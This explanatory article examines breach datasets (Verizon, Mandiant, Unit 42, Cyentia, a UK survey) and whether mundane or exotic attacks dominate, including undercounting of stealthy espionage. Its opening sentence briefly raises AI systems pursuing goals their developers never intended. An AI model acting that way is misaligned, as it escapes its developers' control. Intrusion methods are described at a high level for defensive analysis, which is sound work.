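# Mundane and exotic attacks in breach data, and the parallel dispute over AI failures

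## What the claim says and where it came from

A data breach is the theft or exposure of information that an organisation meant to keep private. Investigators have counted and classified breaches since the mid-2000s. Their counts helped form a common view among security practitioners that most breaches begin with a stolen password, a deceptive email or a software flaw that already had a fix, and that organisations are therefore wrong to worry about brilliant attackers with secret tools. Many of the numbers behind this view came from the American telecommunications company Verizon, which has published an annual study of breaches since 2008. The view matters in practice because time a security team spends preparing for a rare attack is not available for the common ones. People who work on AI safety have a similar dispute over whether work on familiar harms, such as error and misuse, should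 displace work on AI systems that pursue goals their developers never intended.

### One intrusion, step by step

Verizon's *2012 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2012) describes a simplified, hypothetical intrusion. An attacker emails an executive, who opens the attachment. This is phishing, a deceptive message that the victim answers in their own time. Pretexting is the live or sustained version, such as a series of phone calls from someone posing as the IT help desk. The method that first gets an attacker inside, in this case phishing, is called the initial access vector. The attachment installs malicious software on the executive's laptop and opens a backdoor, a hidden channel through which the attacker can come and go. The attacker reads the executive's email, then gets lucky when the laptop connects to a new file server whose access controls a system administrator has set wrongly.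 The attacker copies the company's intellectual property from that server. An extortionist would then encrypt the files, or threaten to publish them, and demand payment.

Dwell time is the period between entry and discovery. In the cases behind the 2012 edition, more than half of the victims took months or years to notice the breach.

An attacker can also start with credential abuse, which means logging in with stolen, guessed or leaked passwords, keys or tokens. The usual defence is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. A known vulnerability is a publicly disclosed flaw that normally has a patch, and attackers look for machines whose owners have not installed it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. Either kind of flaw may be in an edge device, meaning a firewall, VPN gateway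 or router at the border of the network. In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker gets in through software or a service that the victim trusts. The ranking of these routes changes over time. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) ranks exploited vulnerabilities first, ahead of phishing and credential abuse.

The statistics depend on Verizon's distinction between incidents and breaches. An incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party, so a flood of traffic that knocks a website offline is normally an incident but not a breach.

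Verizon used the phishing example to argue that breaking the chain of events at any point stops the intrusion. Staff training or email filtering might have kept the message from working, and antivirus software and restricted user rights might have stopped the malware. Filtering outbound traffic might have cut off the backdoor, and checking configuration changes might have caught the administrator's mistake.

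### Technique, attacker and effort

The most workable way to distinguish mundane from exotic attacks is by technique. A mundane attack uses widely known, cheap means, such as a stolen password, a phishing message or a flaw that already has a patch. An exotic attack needs rare skill, money or secret knowledge, such as a privately held zero-day or a backdoor planted in trusted software. But people also use these words to describe the attacker (a petty criminal versus an intelligence service) or the effort an operation takes, and the same intrusion is often mundane in one sense and exotic in another.

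State hackers who log in with somebody's password are the standard example. In *Credential Stealing as an Attack Vector*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) put the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management in this class because Chinese hackers had used stolen credentials. He also included the breach of Hacking Team, a company that sold hacking tools. A reader replied by quoting the Hacking Team intruder, who said he got in through a zero-day in an embedded device after two weeks of reverse engineering. Another reader added that the intruder stole credentials only after the zero-day had let him into the network. An activist with no state behind him therefore used an exotic technique to get in and a mundane one to move around, and a single label would describe only half of the attack.

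Attackers may also put more effort into some stages of an intrusion than others. Spies favour phishing as a way in, according to Verizon's *2013 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2013), but the malware it delivers can be quite advanced. A count by initial access vector groups such cases with the crudest phishing fraud.

### Three claims in one

The conventional wisdom combines a descriptive claim that most breaches begin by mundane means, a causal claim that basic controls would prevent most of them, and a normative claim that attention to exotic attacks is misplaced. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the next, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

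Breach counts are evidence about the descriptive claim if the people counting separate known flaws from zero-days and can say how their sample relates to breaches in general. The counts omit intrusions that nobody notices, which matters a lot if skilled attackers are better at staying hidden.

The causal claim needs more evidence than counts, such as a comparison of similar organisations with and without a given control, or of the same organisations before and after they adopt it. Investigators' verdicts are weaker evidence, because an investigator sees the route the attacker took but has to guess which route the attacker would have tried next. In 2012 Verizon reported that 96% of the breach victims subject to the payment card industry's security standard had not met it. Verizon thought that proper compliance could have prevented some part of nearly every breach, but acknowledged that the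 intruders might have found other tactics against a compliant firm. The 96% is also hard to interpret without the compliance rate among similar firms that were not breached.

The normative claim requires the most evidence. It depends on how much damage each kind of attack does, what the defences cost, how much organisations already spend on each, and how much another hour or dollar would reduce the loss. A rare kind of attack can still deserve more money if it is ruinous when it happens, or if it is rare only because people already guard against it.

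### Verizon's ratings

All three claims appear in the first of the annual studies, Verizon's *2008 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which drew on more than 500 of the company's own forensic investigations from 2004 to 2007. The investigators rated 83% of attacks as "not highly difficult" and judged that reasonable controls could have avoided 87% of the breaches. Verizon's advice was to "achieve 'essential' then worry about 'excellent'". Because only 15% of its cases were fully targeted, it also asked whether the large sums spent on defence against targeted attacks were warranted.

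Investigators rated attack difficulty on four levels, with 3% rated none (the average user could have done it), 52% low, 28% moderate and 17% high. The 83% described as "not highly difficult" combines the first three levels, so it includes moderate attacks, which by Verizon's definition involved skilled techniques, minor customisation or significant resources. Attacks that were easy in the ordinary sense made up 55%.

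Verizon's advice, too, was milder than the slogan that grew out of it. It recommended putting essential controls in place everywhere, then adding advanced ones where needed. Verizon reasoned that criminals who want money reach the most victims by spending little effort on each, so they pass over a well-defended target while an easier one is available. That reasoning applies to thieves of card numbers but not to an attacker who wants one particular organisation's secrets, and Verizon made an exception for information of unusually high value.

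The 2012 edition reported the most widely quoted figures, that 96% of attacks were not highly difficult and that 97% of breaches were avoidable through simple or intermediate controls. It covered 855 breaches, but both figures come only from the 90 that Verizon investigated itself. The other 765 came from police forces and other agencies, which did not record difficulty. The 4% of attacks that were highly difficult is therefore about four cases.

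For that edition, Verizon rated the difficulty of the break-in separately from that of the attacker's later steps. The break-in was at least moderately difficult in just under a quarter of cases, and the later steps were in nearly twice as many. Attackers whose later steps were moderately or highly difficult took 99% of the compromised records in those cases. A few very large thefts dominate any such total, so the 99% figure doesn't describe a typical case, just as the 96% figure doesn't measure harm.

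Verizon classed the recommended preventive measures as simple and cheap in 63% of cases, intermediate in 31%, difficult and expensive in 3% and unknown in 3%. The first two categories add up to 94%, so the published avoidability figure of 97% is correct only if the unknown cases are excluded or counted as avoidable. A more important qualification is that the simple and cheap share fell to 40% among organisations with at least 1,000 employees, with 55% intermediate. Roughly half of the victims in the full set of 855 were restaurants, and Verizon's remedy for small businesses of that kind was to change the default password on the till system and put a firewall in front of remote access. That advice would be of little use to a bank or a manufacturer. Verizon described the breaches as avoidable "at least in hindsight" and did not claim that its sample represented all breaches.

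Later accounts left out most of this. Rash (2012), in *Verizon Data Breach Report Offers Scary Truths About Security*, told readers of the trade publication eWeek that 96% of attacks "were avoidable", although that figure described how difficult the attacks were. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada also conflated difficulty with avoidability, citing the attacks' low sophistication as proof that most breaches were avoidable. A digest from the privacy professionals' association, IAPP's *Verizon* (2012), reported the 97% figure as a finding about 850 breaches. Difficulty and avoidability are different because an easy attack can be expensive to prevent across ten thousand machines, while a single routine precaution can stop a clever attack.

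ASIS International's *Organizations Should Emphasize Basic Security Measures According to Verizon Report* (2012) quoted Jay Jacobs, of Verizon's investigative team, as saying that attackers "are not being forced to change their tactics very much". On this view, the attacks were easy because the defences were poor, and the figures describe what worked against the victims of 2011 but are little guide to what the attackers could have done if pressed. The 2013 edition of Verizon's report stated outright that a difficulty rating reflects the defender's readiness more than the attacker's skill.

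The same edition shows how much the ratings depend on whose cases are included. Investigators rated 78% of initial intrusions as low or very low in difficulty, and none as high. For the later steps, the share rated highly difficult rose from 4% to 21% in a single year. Verizon attributed the rise to more espionage cases, after it had gained contributors and state-affiliated attackers had come to account for about a fifth of the breaches. The ratings also covered several hundred cases, up from 90. Because the sample changed in these ways, the rise should not be read as a fivefold advance in criminal skill.

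### Mickens and the Mossad

The most quoted statement of the normative claim comes from a comic essay, *This World of Ours* (2014). James Mickens wrote it for the magazine of USENIX, an association for computing researchers and engineers, while he was a researcher at Microsoft. He complained that security researchers focus on far-fetched threats, such as pacemakers that an enemy can control with a garage door opener and a crisp tube, while ordinary people still have no good way to produce strong passwords they can remember. He divided adversaries into two kinds, "Mossad or not-Mossad", after the Israeli intelligence service. In his view, a good password and some caution about suspicious emails will probably be enough against a former partner or a criminal gang, but nothing will work against the Mossad. The remedies his table lists for that case include magical amulets and faking your own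 death.

Mickens argues, through jokes, that cheap measures suffice against ordinary attackers and no measure suffices against a state, so effort spent on elaborate defences is wasted in both cases. He offered no data, and he was writing mainly about what academics should study, not how a hospital should divide its security budget. The conclusion also depends on both premises, so it no longer follows if defenders can slow a state attacker down at a reasonable price.

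### Joyce's account from the other side

A state attacker addressed that question two years later. Rob Joyce (2016) gave the talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* at USENIX's Enigma conference in San Francisco. He was then chief of Tailored Access Operations, the unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that breaks into foreign networks. He described six stages of an intrusion: reconnaissance, initial exploitation, establishing persistence (a lasting foothold), installing tools, moving laterally through the network to the valuable data, and collecting that data and getting it out.

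The NSA's top hacking boss said that zero-days were overrated, according to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016). He told the audience that in big corporate networks "persistence and focus will get you in without a zero day", by routes that were easier, less risky and more productive. He named malicious email attachments, attacks from infected websites, removable media and known flaws that nobody had patched. His hackers kept finding administrators' credentials left in scripts, networks with no internal divisions, and logs full of suspicious activity that no one had followed up. When the NSA tested a network, reported its weaknesses and came back two years later, many of the same faults were still there.

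This is good evidence that a highly capable attacker often prefers mundane means, and it comes from someone in a position to know. But it is one official's testimony, without counts, and it concerns large corporate networks. Harder targets may require other methods. His agency also had an interest in the subject, and he said in the same talk that the NSA held very few zero-days. *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit* (Ferran, 2016) mentions Stuxnet alongside the talk. That malware used four zero-days to attack an Iranian nuclear plant, and many people believe it was a joint American and Israeli operation.

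Joyce's advice fits badly with Mickens's fatalism. "Well-run networks really do make our job hard," he said of the NSA's work. He recommended basic measures such as prompt patching and tight permissions, along with some that take much more work, including allowing only approved programs to run, dividing the network into segments, and watching for legitimate accounts that start to behave oddly. He also urged defenders of anything valuable to think about what an "apex predator" would do to get it, which means paying attention to sophisticated attackers. Schneier built his essay on the talk and concluded that organisations should strengthen their logins and get better at catching intruders who are already inside, though he added that fixing vulnerabilities was still vital.

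## What breach datasets, incident responders and surveys report

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) is the usual source for people who want counts rather than testimony like Joyce's. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Verizon found that attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, by phishing in 16%, by credential abuse in 13% and by pretexting in 6%. Other organisations that count intrusions rank these methods differently, in large part because they count different victims' cases and label them differently.

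### How Verizon builds its dataset

Verizon now combines its own investigations with publicly disclosed incidents and records from almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police agencies such as the FBI, cyber insurers, and firms that negotiate ransom payments. Contributors join and leave, so the mix of cases can change between editions, as it did in 2013.

Contributors record incidents differently, so Verizon converts all their records to a common coding scheme, VERIS (the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing). A VERIS record describes who was behind the incident, what they did, which assets they affected, and whether they harmed confidentiality, integrity or availability. VERIS groups actions into seven categories: malware, hacking, social (deceiving or pressuring people), misuse, physical, error and environmental. Each category is divided into varieties,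 such as phishing or the use of stolen credentials.

One breach can receive several of these codes. If an intruder phishes an employee, installs a keylogger and then logs in with the captured password, the record includes a social action, a malware action and a hacking action, so the shares for all actions add up to more than 100%. In the 2026 edition, hacking appears in 64% of breaches, malware in 63% and social actions in 21%.

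Verizon's first-access figures leave out breaches caused by error or misuse, such as an employee sending a file to the wrong person or an insider abusing legitimate access, because nobody had to break in. Such cases make up about 11% of breaches, so the 31% share for exploitation is closer to 28% of all breaches.

Verizon also drops a case from the denominator when the relevant detail is unknown. Suppose investigators handle 100 breaches, establish how the intruder got in for 60, and find phishing in 15 of those. The phishing share is then 25%, although phishing was confirmed in only 15% of all the breaches. The 25% figure is a fair estimate if the 40 unsolved cases resemble the solved ones. They may not, since an intruder who logs in with a valid password can leave fewer traces than one who breaks into a server.

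Excluding unknown cases affects some figures more than others. Verizon could name the specific kind of asset involved in only 9,723 breaches, fewer than half. The first-access shares are based on 20,023 cases, close to the whole dataset once errors and misuse are removed, so few can have been excluded as unknown. But the four named methods add up to only 66%, and some of the remaining third may be cases that nobody could classify. Verizon's chart of all actions has a large "Other" category, which it says includes hacking and malware that it knew had occurred but could not see clearly enough to label.

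Verizon gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for breaches, which is small because the sample is large. This margin covers only random error, and the way cases enter the sample is a more serious problem. Verizon calls it a sample of convenience, and it includes no undetected intrusions.

For the 2026 edition, Verizon also expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware gangs' activity. Each victim of a campaign counts as a separate breach, so one group that attacks one widely used product can add many breaches that all began the same way. The extra data gives a fuller picture of who was affected, but it makes comparison with earlier editions harder and gives more weight to the kinds of attack that leave a public list of victims.

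Ransomware appears in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's dataset, though Verizon acknowledges that it may be overrepresented because samples are easy to find. The gangs' announcements are also unreliable, since some repost old breaches or invent new ones. When Verizon compared the gangs' victim lists with payments into their cryptocurrency wallets, the median gang had received payment from about 9% of its listed victims. In separate data on ransomware cases, 31% of victims paid. Verizon suspects that many of the listed victims are fabricated, but notes that victims who pay quickly may never appear on a list.

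### Why credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%

In the previous edition, credential abuse came first, at 22% of breaches, with exploitation at 20%. A year later, exploitation had risen to 31% and credential abuse had fallen to 13%. A good part of the fall in credential abuse has explanations other than attackers giving up on stolen passwords.

One reason for the nine-point fall in credential abuse is a change in the list of methods. Verizon began to track pretexting as a way in, and the figures count only the earliest listed step that investigators can establish. Suppose a caller persuades a help desk to reset an employee's password and then logs in with the new one. Under the old list, the case counted as credential abuse because the login was the earliest listed step. It now counts as pretexting because the phone call is also listed and came first. Verizon calculated that credential abuse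 would have stood at 16% under the old list, so the new category explains three of the nine points. Pretexting itself was about as common as the year before.

The growth of the dataset may explain some of the rest. These figures are shares of a total, so a few large campaigns using one method can lower the shares of the others even if attackers use them just as often. If 1,000 breaches had the previous year's shares, 200 would have begun with exploitation and 220 with credential abuse. Adding 160 exploitation cases and nothing else would raise exploitation to 31% and lower credential abuse to 19%. The actual change in the sample was more complicated than this illustration, because phishing stayed at 16% when it should have shrunk too.

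Credential abuse ranks first again when every step of the intrusion is counted, occurring in 39% of breaches outside error and misuse. Verizon's chart of all actions, which has a slightly different base, shows stolen credentials in 36% of breaches and exploitation in 32%. Exploitation is about as common in the full count as it is at the first step, while credential abuse is nearly three times as common. In these records, attackers use software flaws mostly to get in, but they use credentials both to get in and to move around afterwards.

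A company that wants to know where intruders will try to enter should look at the first step. For a decision on whether to invest in MFA or tighter account controls, the 39% is more relevant, because login controls can stop an intruder who has already got in another way. Verizon makes the same argument for keeping credential abuse a priority.

Exploitation's lead over phishing also varies widely by industry. Verizon reports that it is 38% to 13% in manufacturing, 34% to 22% in education and 20% to 14% in healthcare, but only 22% to 20% in finance. A bank that set its priorities by the overall figures would greatly overestimate exploitation's lead among its peers.

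### Whose cases get counted

The other widely cited ranking is in *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the cases where Mandiant could identify the method. Voice phishing followed at 11%, then prior compromise at 10%, stolen credentials at 9%, compromised or malicious websites at 8%, email phishing and insiders at 6% each, and compromised third parties at 5%. Mandiant assigns one method to each case, so these shares and the remaining 13% add up to 100%.

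Mandiant and Verizon report nearly the same share for exploitation, 32% and 31%. Exploits had already led Mandiant's ranking in each of the five previous years, but they first led Verizon's in 2026, after the company had added more bulk data on large campaigns. The shares may be close because attackers changed their methods or because Verizon's sample became more like Mandiant's. Probably both are true to some degree, but the published shares aren't enough to separate the two effects.

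Mandiant's categories also differ from Verizon's. Prior compromise means that one group broke in and a second group took over the access, often after buying it. The intrusion began with whatever the first group did, which in ransomware cases was most often a compromised website. Mandiant's stolen credentials category typically covers cases where the earliest sign of an intruder is a login with a valid account. Some of these intrusions may have begun with credential phishing that investigators never found.

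The two samples contain very different mixes of crime. Ransomware accounts for 13% of Mandiant's investigations and 48% of Verizon's breaches. Mandiant's statistics cover what it calls targeted attacks, and 16% of the groups it encountered in 2025 were engaged in espionage, twice the share of the year before. Its clients also chose to call in a specialist firm, so they are unlikely to include a small business that simply restores its files from a backup.

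Even within Mandiant's own work, the ranking varies greatly with the type of case. In ransomware cases, prior compromise leads at 30%, followed by exploits at 27% and brute force (automated password guessing) at 20%. In cloud intrusions, exploits account for only 6%, while voice phishing leads at 23%, followed by third-party compromise at 17%, stolen credentials at 16% and email phishing at 15%. The overall ranking therefore depends on how many ransomware and cloud cases Mandiant happened to handle that year.

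The share of Mandiant's cases that began with an exploit also varied by region. It was 51% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, against 28% in the Americas. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, it fell from 64% to 33% in a single year. A few large campaigns or a different set of clients could easily produce such a swing in a regional sample, and either seems more likely than attackers in one region changing their habits so quickly.

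Surveys also cover organisations that never hired an investigator, so their results don't depend on who calls for help. The most useful is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) and interior ministry (the Home Office). It covered a representative sample of businesses and charities between August and December 2025, and found that 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Phishing had affected 38% of all businesses, or nearly nine in ten of those that noticed a breach or attack. Just over half of the businesses that noticed one had experienced only phishing. Impersonation of the organisation or its staff had affected 12% of businesses, and ransomware 1%.

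These figures come closest to the popular view that phishing is everywhere, but they measure something different from Verizon's and Mandiant's. The survey counts attacks as well as breaches, so a business can be counted under phishing even if no attacker got in. Only 19% of the affected businesses reported any negative outcome, and the median cost of the most disruptive event was £0. The survey is good evidence of what organisations commonly face but much weaker evidence of how serious intrusions begin, and it misses whatever respondents failed to notice or chose not to report.

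The survey's results also depend on whether crimes or victims are counted. DSIT and the Home Office estimated that UK businesses experienced 5.19 million cyber crimes (a narrower category than breaches and attacks) in the year, of which about 70,000, or little more than 1%, did not involve phishing. But 19% of businesses had been victims of some cyber crime and 3% had been victims of a kind other than phishing, which is about one victim in six. The shares differ because some businesses suffer phishing crimes repeatedly. The average victim reported 19 cyber crimes in the year, while the median victim reported three.

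### How labels change the ranking

Investigators with similar clients can publish very different headline findings. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents that the security company's response team, Unit 42, handled in 2025, mostly for large organisations. It attributes 65% of initial access to "identity-based" techniques. This appears to contradict Verizon and Mandiant, who both rank exploited vulnerabilities first.

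The 65% covers much more than stolen passwords. Expert Insights' *90% of Breaches Linked to Preventable Gaps, Unit 42 Finds* breaks it down into 33% for phishing and other social engineering, 21% for credential misuse and brute force, and 11% for badly configured permissions and abuse by insiders. Verizon and Mandiant would spread these cases over several categories.

The same grouping also changes their rankings. Verizon's phishing, credential abuse and pretexting add up to 35%, more than the 31% for exploitation. In Mandiant's data, voice phishing, email phishing, stolen credentials and insiders add up to 32%, the same as exploits. So Verizon could have reported in 2026, from the same records, that attackers got in more often by deceiving people or using their logins than by exploitation. Exploitation comes first partly because it is one large category, while methods aimed at people and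 accounts are split into several smaller ones.

Relabelling explains only part of the gap between 32% or 35% and 65%. The mix of cases may explain some of the rest. In Mandiant's cloud intrusions, the same four categories total 68%, so a firm that handled mainly cloud cases would report a figure like Unit 42's. But data from online business software was relevant to only 23% of Palo Alto Networks' cases, so the mix of cases can't be the full explanation. The company also reports that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations. That figure covers every stage of an intrusion, so it isn't comparable with first-access figures. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, including ones for managing identities, which is a reason to look closely at such a broad category.

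Passwords rank clearly first in Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which uses a different method of counting based on public records such as breach disclosures, company filings and lawsuits. The research firm took its incidents from a commercial database of more than 150,000 and matched them, partly by software and partly by hand, to the entry techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The use of valid accounts was the most common technique throughout 2016 to 2024, with shares between 43% and 60%. In 2024 its share was 46%, ahead of exploited public-facing applications at 34% and phishing at 28%.

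Cyentia can assign several entry techniques to one incident, so its shares for 2024 add up to about 150%. If an attacker phishes a password and logs in with it, Cyentia can count the incident under both phishing and valid accounts, whereas Verizon would record only the phishing as first access. Cyentia's 46% is therefore more comparable to Verizon's 39% for credential abuse at any point in a breach than to its 13% for credential abuse as first access. Cyentia's study also ends in 2024, before most of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 edition. In the edition that covered most of 2024, Verizon ranked credential abuse first too.

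Cyentia uses some labels in its own way. It extends ATT&CK's category for trusted relationships, which covers access through outside companies, to certain kinds of misuse by insiders and contractors. Its category for added hardware consists mostly of devices that criminals attach to payment terminals to copy card details, so readers who assume from the name that it refers to espionage would greatly overcount the exotic attacks in the data.

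Cyentia tested how much its ranking depended on the source by applying the same classification scheme to 2024 incidents from Feedly, a service that collects reports of attacks from news and other online sources. The year was also the same, but phishing came first in the Feedly data and valid accounts second. Exploited public-facing applications dropped from second place to sixth, and supply-chain compromise rose from last place to third. Cyentia suspects that journalists have more reason to look for a supply-chain story than companies have to put one in an official disclosure. That may be right, but these data don't show how far the press exaggerates such attacks or how far companies leave them out.

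### Where the counts agree

| Source | Cases | What the percentages measure | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Over 22,000 breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | Earliest known step, without error and misuse | Exploitation 31%, phishing 16%, credential abuse 13% |
| Mandiant | Its own investigations in 2025 | One way in per case, where identified | Exploits 32%, voice phishing 11%, prior compromise 10% |
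| Palo Alto Networks | Over 750 major incidents in 2025 | Initial access, in broad groups | Identity-based techniques 65% |
| Cyentia Institute | Publicly recorded incidents in 2024 | Every entry technique identified | Valid accounts 46%, exploited applications 34%, phishing 28% |
| DSIT and the Home Office | Survey of UK businesses in 2025 | Businesses that noticed each kind of breach or attack | Phishing 38%, impersonation 12%, ransomware 1% |

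Deceiving people and abusing accounts are major routes of attack in every collection of investigated or publicly recorded intrusions, and exploiting software ranks near the top wherever it has its own category. Their ranking is much less certain, because adding a category or counting differently can reverse it. Claims that one method has "overtaken" another deserve particular caution when the two are close or the sample has changed.

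The evidence only partly supports the common belief that most breaches begin with a stolen password. Stolen credentials were the first known step in 13% of Verizon's cases and 9% of Mandiant's. Attackers use somebody's credentials at some stage in about two-fifths of Verizon's breaches, a larger share but still less than half. Cyentia's figure exceeded half in some earlier years, which may be one reason the belief is so widespread.

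It is harder to tell from these rankings whether most breaches begin by mundane means in general. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings on Google's website, Kutscher (2026) attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures". This is the judgement of a Mandiant executive with access to the cases, but no category in the firm's ranking measures such failures. Exploits, its largest category, include flaws with and without an available patch, and the three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were zero-days.

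In Verizon's figures, phishing, pretexting and credential abuse, which are nearly always mundane, account for 35% of first access. Exploited vulnerabilities account for another 31%, and Verizon has not published a breakdown of the remaining third. Even if nothing in that third were mundane, mundane methods would still make up a majority as long as about half of the exploited flaws already had a patch when attackers used them.

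## What breach counts leave out

These shares count only breaches that somebody found and classified. If exotic intrusions are harder to find than mundane ones, they make up a larger share of breaches than the published figures suggest. Nobody has directly measured the difference in detection rates, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to reverse the ranking, and several kinds of evidence help estimate its actual size.

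### How a breach gets into the data

In an appendix to the 2026 edition of Verizon's report, the cyber risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue lists the conditions a breach must meet to appear there. The attack had to succeed, someone had to notice it, the case had to meet Verizon's quality criteria, and the information had to reach a contributor. He warns readers not to mistake the resulting figures for probabilities. Ransomware accounted for 48% of the breaches that met these conditions, but that does not mean an organisation has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack.

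Breach counts include only attacks that succeeded. A company whose email filter blocks every phishing message adds nothing to the dataset, so the counts can't show which methods attackers try most often.

Many victims never notice a breach or never report it. Verizon acknowledges that its sample is more likely to include publicly disclosed breaches and less likely to include classified ones. The shortage of classified cases matters especially for exotic attacks, because a foreign government would probably use its best tools against armed forces and intelligence agencies.

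An incident meets the quality criteria only if investigators identified at least one category of action, such as hacking or malware. If a company finds its customer records for sale and never learns how they got out, the incident would normally fail this test.

Other cases enter the dataset with some details missing, and we can calculate limits on the error this causes. Verizon found state-affiliated attackers in close to 15% of the 16,491 breaches where it knew what kind of outsider was responsible. Outsiders were behind roughly 19,700 breaches in all, so the true share could be anywhere from about 13%, if none of the other 3,200 or so involved a state, to about 29%, if all of them did. We can't calculate such limits for breaches that nobody noticed, because nobody knows how many there are.

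### How unequal counting distorts the shares

Suppose 1,000 breaches occur in a year, 900 of them mundane and 100 exotic. Suppose also that 60% of the mundane breaches pass every filter and enter the dataset, but only 10% of the exotic ones do. The dataset then contains 540 mundane breaches and 10 exotic ones, so exotic attacks make up 1.8% of it (10 of 550), although their true share is 10%.

These numbers are invented, but moderate differences at each stage are enough to produce a sixfold difference in counting rates. This would happen if victims were half as likely to notice an exotic breach as a mundane one and half as likely to report it once they had, and if investigators were two-thirds as likely to establish how it happened.

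The correction is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of exotic breaches for each mundane one:

true odds = observed odds × (counting rate for mundane breaches ÷ counting rate for exotic breaches)

In the example, the observed odds are 10 to 540, or 1 to 54. The ratio of the counting rates is 60% ÷ 10%, or 6. Multiplying the observed odds by 6 gives 6 to 54, or 1 to 9, which matches the true odds of 100 to 900.

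If exotic attacks make up 2% of a dataset, mundane ones outnumber them 49 to 1. The two could be equally common in reality only if mundane breaches were 49 times as likely to be counted as exotic ones. For example, if 60% of mundane breaches were counted, the share of exotic ones counted would have to be about 1.2%.

| Mundane counting rate ÷ exotic counting rate | True exotic share when the observed share is 2% |
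|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 6 | 11% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 49 | 50% |

Undercounting could therefore easily make the exotic share several times too low, but it would have to be extreme for exotic attacks to outnumber mundane ones. The margin is much smaller for types of attacker than for types of attack. State-affiliated attackers account for 15% of the observed breaches, so if their breaches were undercounted by a factor of just under six relative to the rest, they would be as common as all the others combined.

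### Why ransomware is visible and espionage is not

Ransomware gangs make money only if their victims know about the attack, so they announce themselves. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker, compared with 10% of all other cases. Spies usually lose access once the victim notices them, so they have a strong reason to stay hidden.

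Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 14 days across all its 2025 investigations, nine days for ransomware and 122 days for espionage. None of the ransomware intrusions went undiscovered for more than a year, but 7% of the others did. Victims also discovered 59% of the other intrusions within a month, so ransomware is not the main reason the overall median is low. Espionage takes unusually long to discover, even compared with other intrusions that don't involve ransomware.

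The true median dwell time for espionage is probably longer, because investigators can calculate dwell time only after someone has found the intrusion. The median therefore excludes spies who are still inside or who left unnoticed.

A breach discovered late still enters the record, so the ratio of 122 days to nine can't be used as the formula's ratio of counting rates. But delay gives an intruder time to finish and leave. Suppose the chance of discovery is the same every day, and defenders would catch half of all spies within 122 days if the spies stayed. A spy who leaves after 60 days then has a 71% chance of escaping notice, unless someone examines the traces later. If the median were nine days, the chance would be about 1%.

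### Zero-days found in retrospect

Researchers can sometimes see in old records what defenders missed at the time. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012), who both worked at the security company Symantec, searched for past zero-day attacks in data from 11 million computers running the company's software. They started with publicly known flaws and identified the malicious files that Symantec's antivirus software linked to each one. They then searched an archive of downloads dating back to February 2008 for the earliest appearance of those files. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, they classed the flaw as a zero-day.

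They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months and an average of 312 days. Two of them appear in the first month of the archive, so they may have begun earlier. Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws were used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

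After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws grew by a factor of between two and 100,000. A flaw can therefore be known only to a few skilled attackers at first and still account for mostly mundane attacks in the records, because so many others exploit it once it is public.

Bilge and Dumitras's search also missed 24 zero-days from the same period that Symantec's own analysts had identified. It missed some because the attack ran through a web page or the malicious file changed with each copy. Only seven zero-days were on both lists. Since each list lacked most of what was on the other, many zero-days were probably missing from both.

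This is strong evidence that exotic attacks can stay hidden for months, but it doesn't give a rate for breaches today. The archive recorded downloads of malicious files, not successful break-ins, and the attacks date from 2008 to 2011. The researchers could also find a zero-day only if the flaw eventually became public.

### BRICKSTORM and Volt Typhoon

A recent espionage campaign shows how an intrusion can outlast the evidence of how it began. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor, BRICKSTORM, that intruders used to keep access to American organisations, including law firms and online software providers. Mandiant attributes the campaign to a suspected Chinese group it calls UNC6201. The group put the backdoor on network appliances that can't run ordinary monitoring software. It then copied sensitive virtual machines, such as the servers that manage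 an organisation's logins, to collect valid credentials, and used them to pass as an administrator.

The average dwell time in BRICKSTORM cases was 393 days, but many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. Even a company that kept them for 360 days would usually have lost the record of the first break-in. Mandiant says that evidence of how the intruder got in will probably not exist in such cases. It ranks entry methods using only cases where it could identify one, so these intrusions tend to be missing from the ranking even after they are discovered.

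Intrusions with long dwell times also enter annual counts late. An intrusion that began in mid-October 2025 and lasted 393 days would be discovered in November 2026, months after Verizon published its figures for that period. According to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*, Google expected in September 2025 that companies might keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years.

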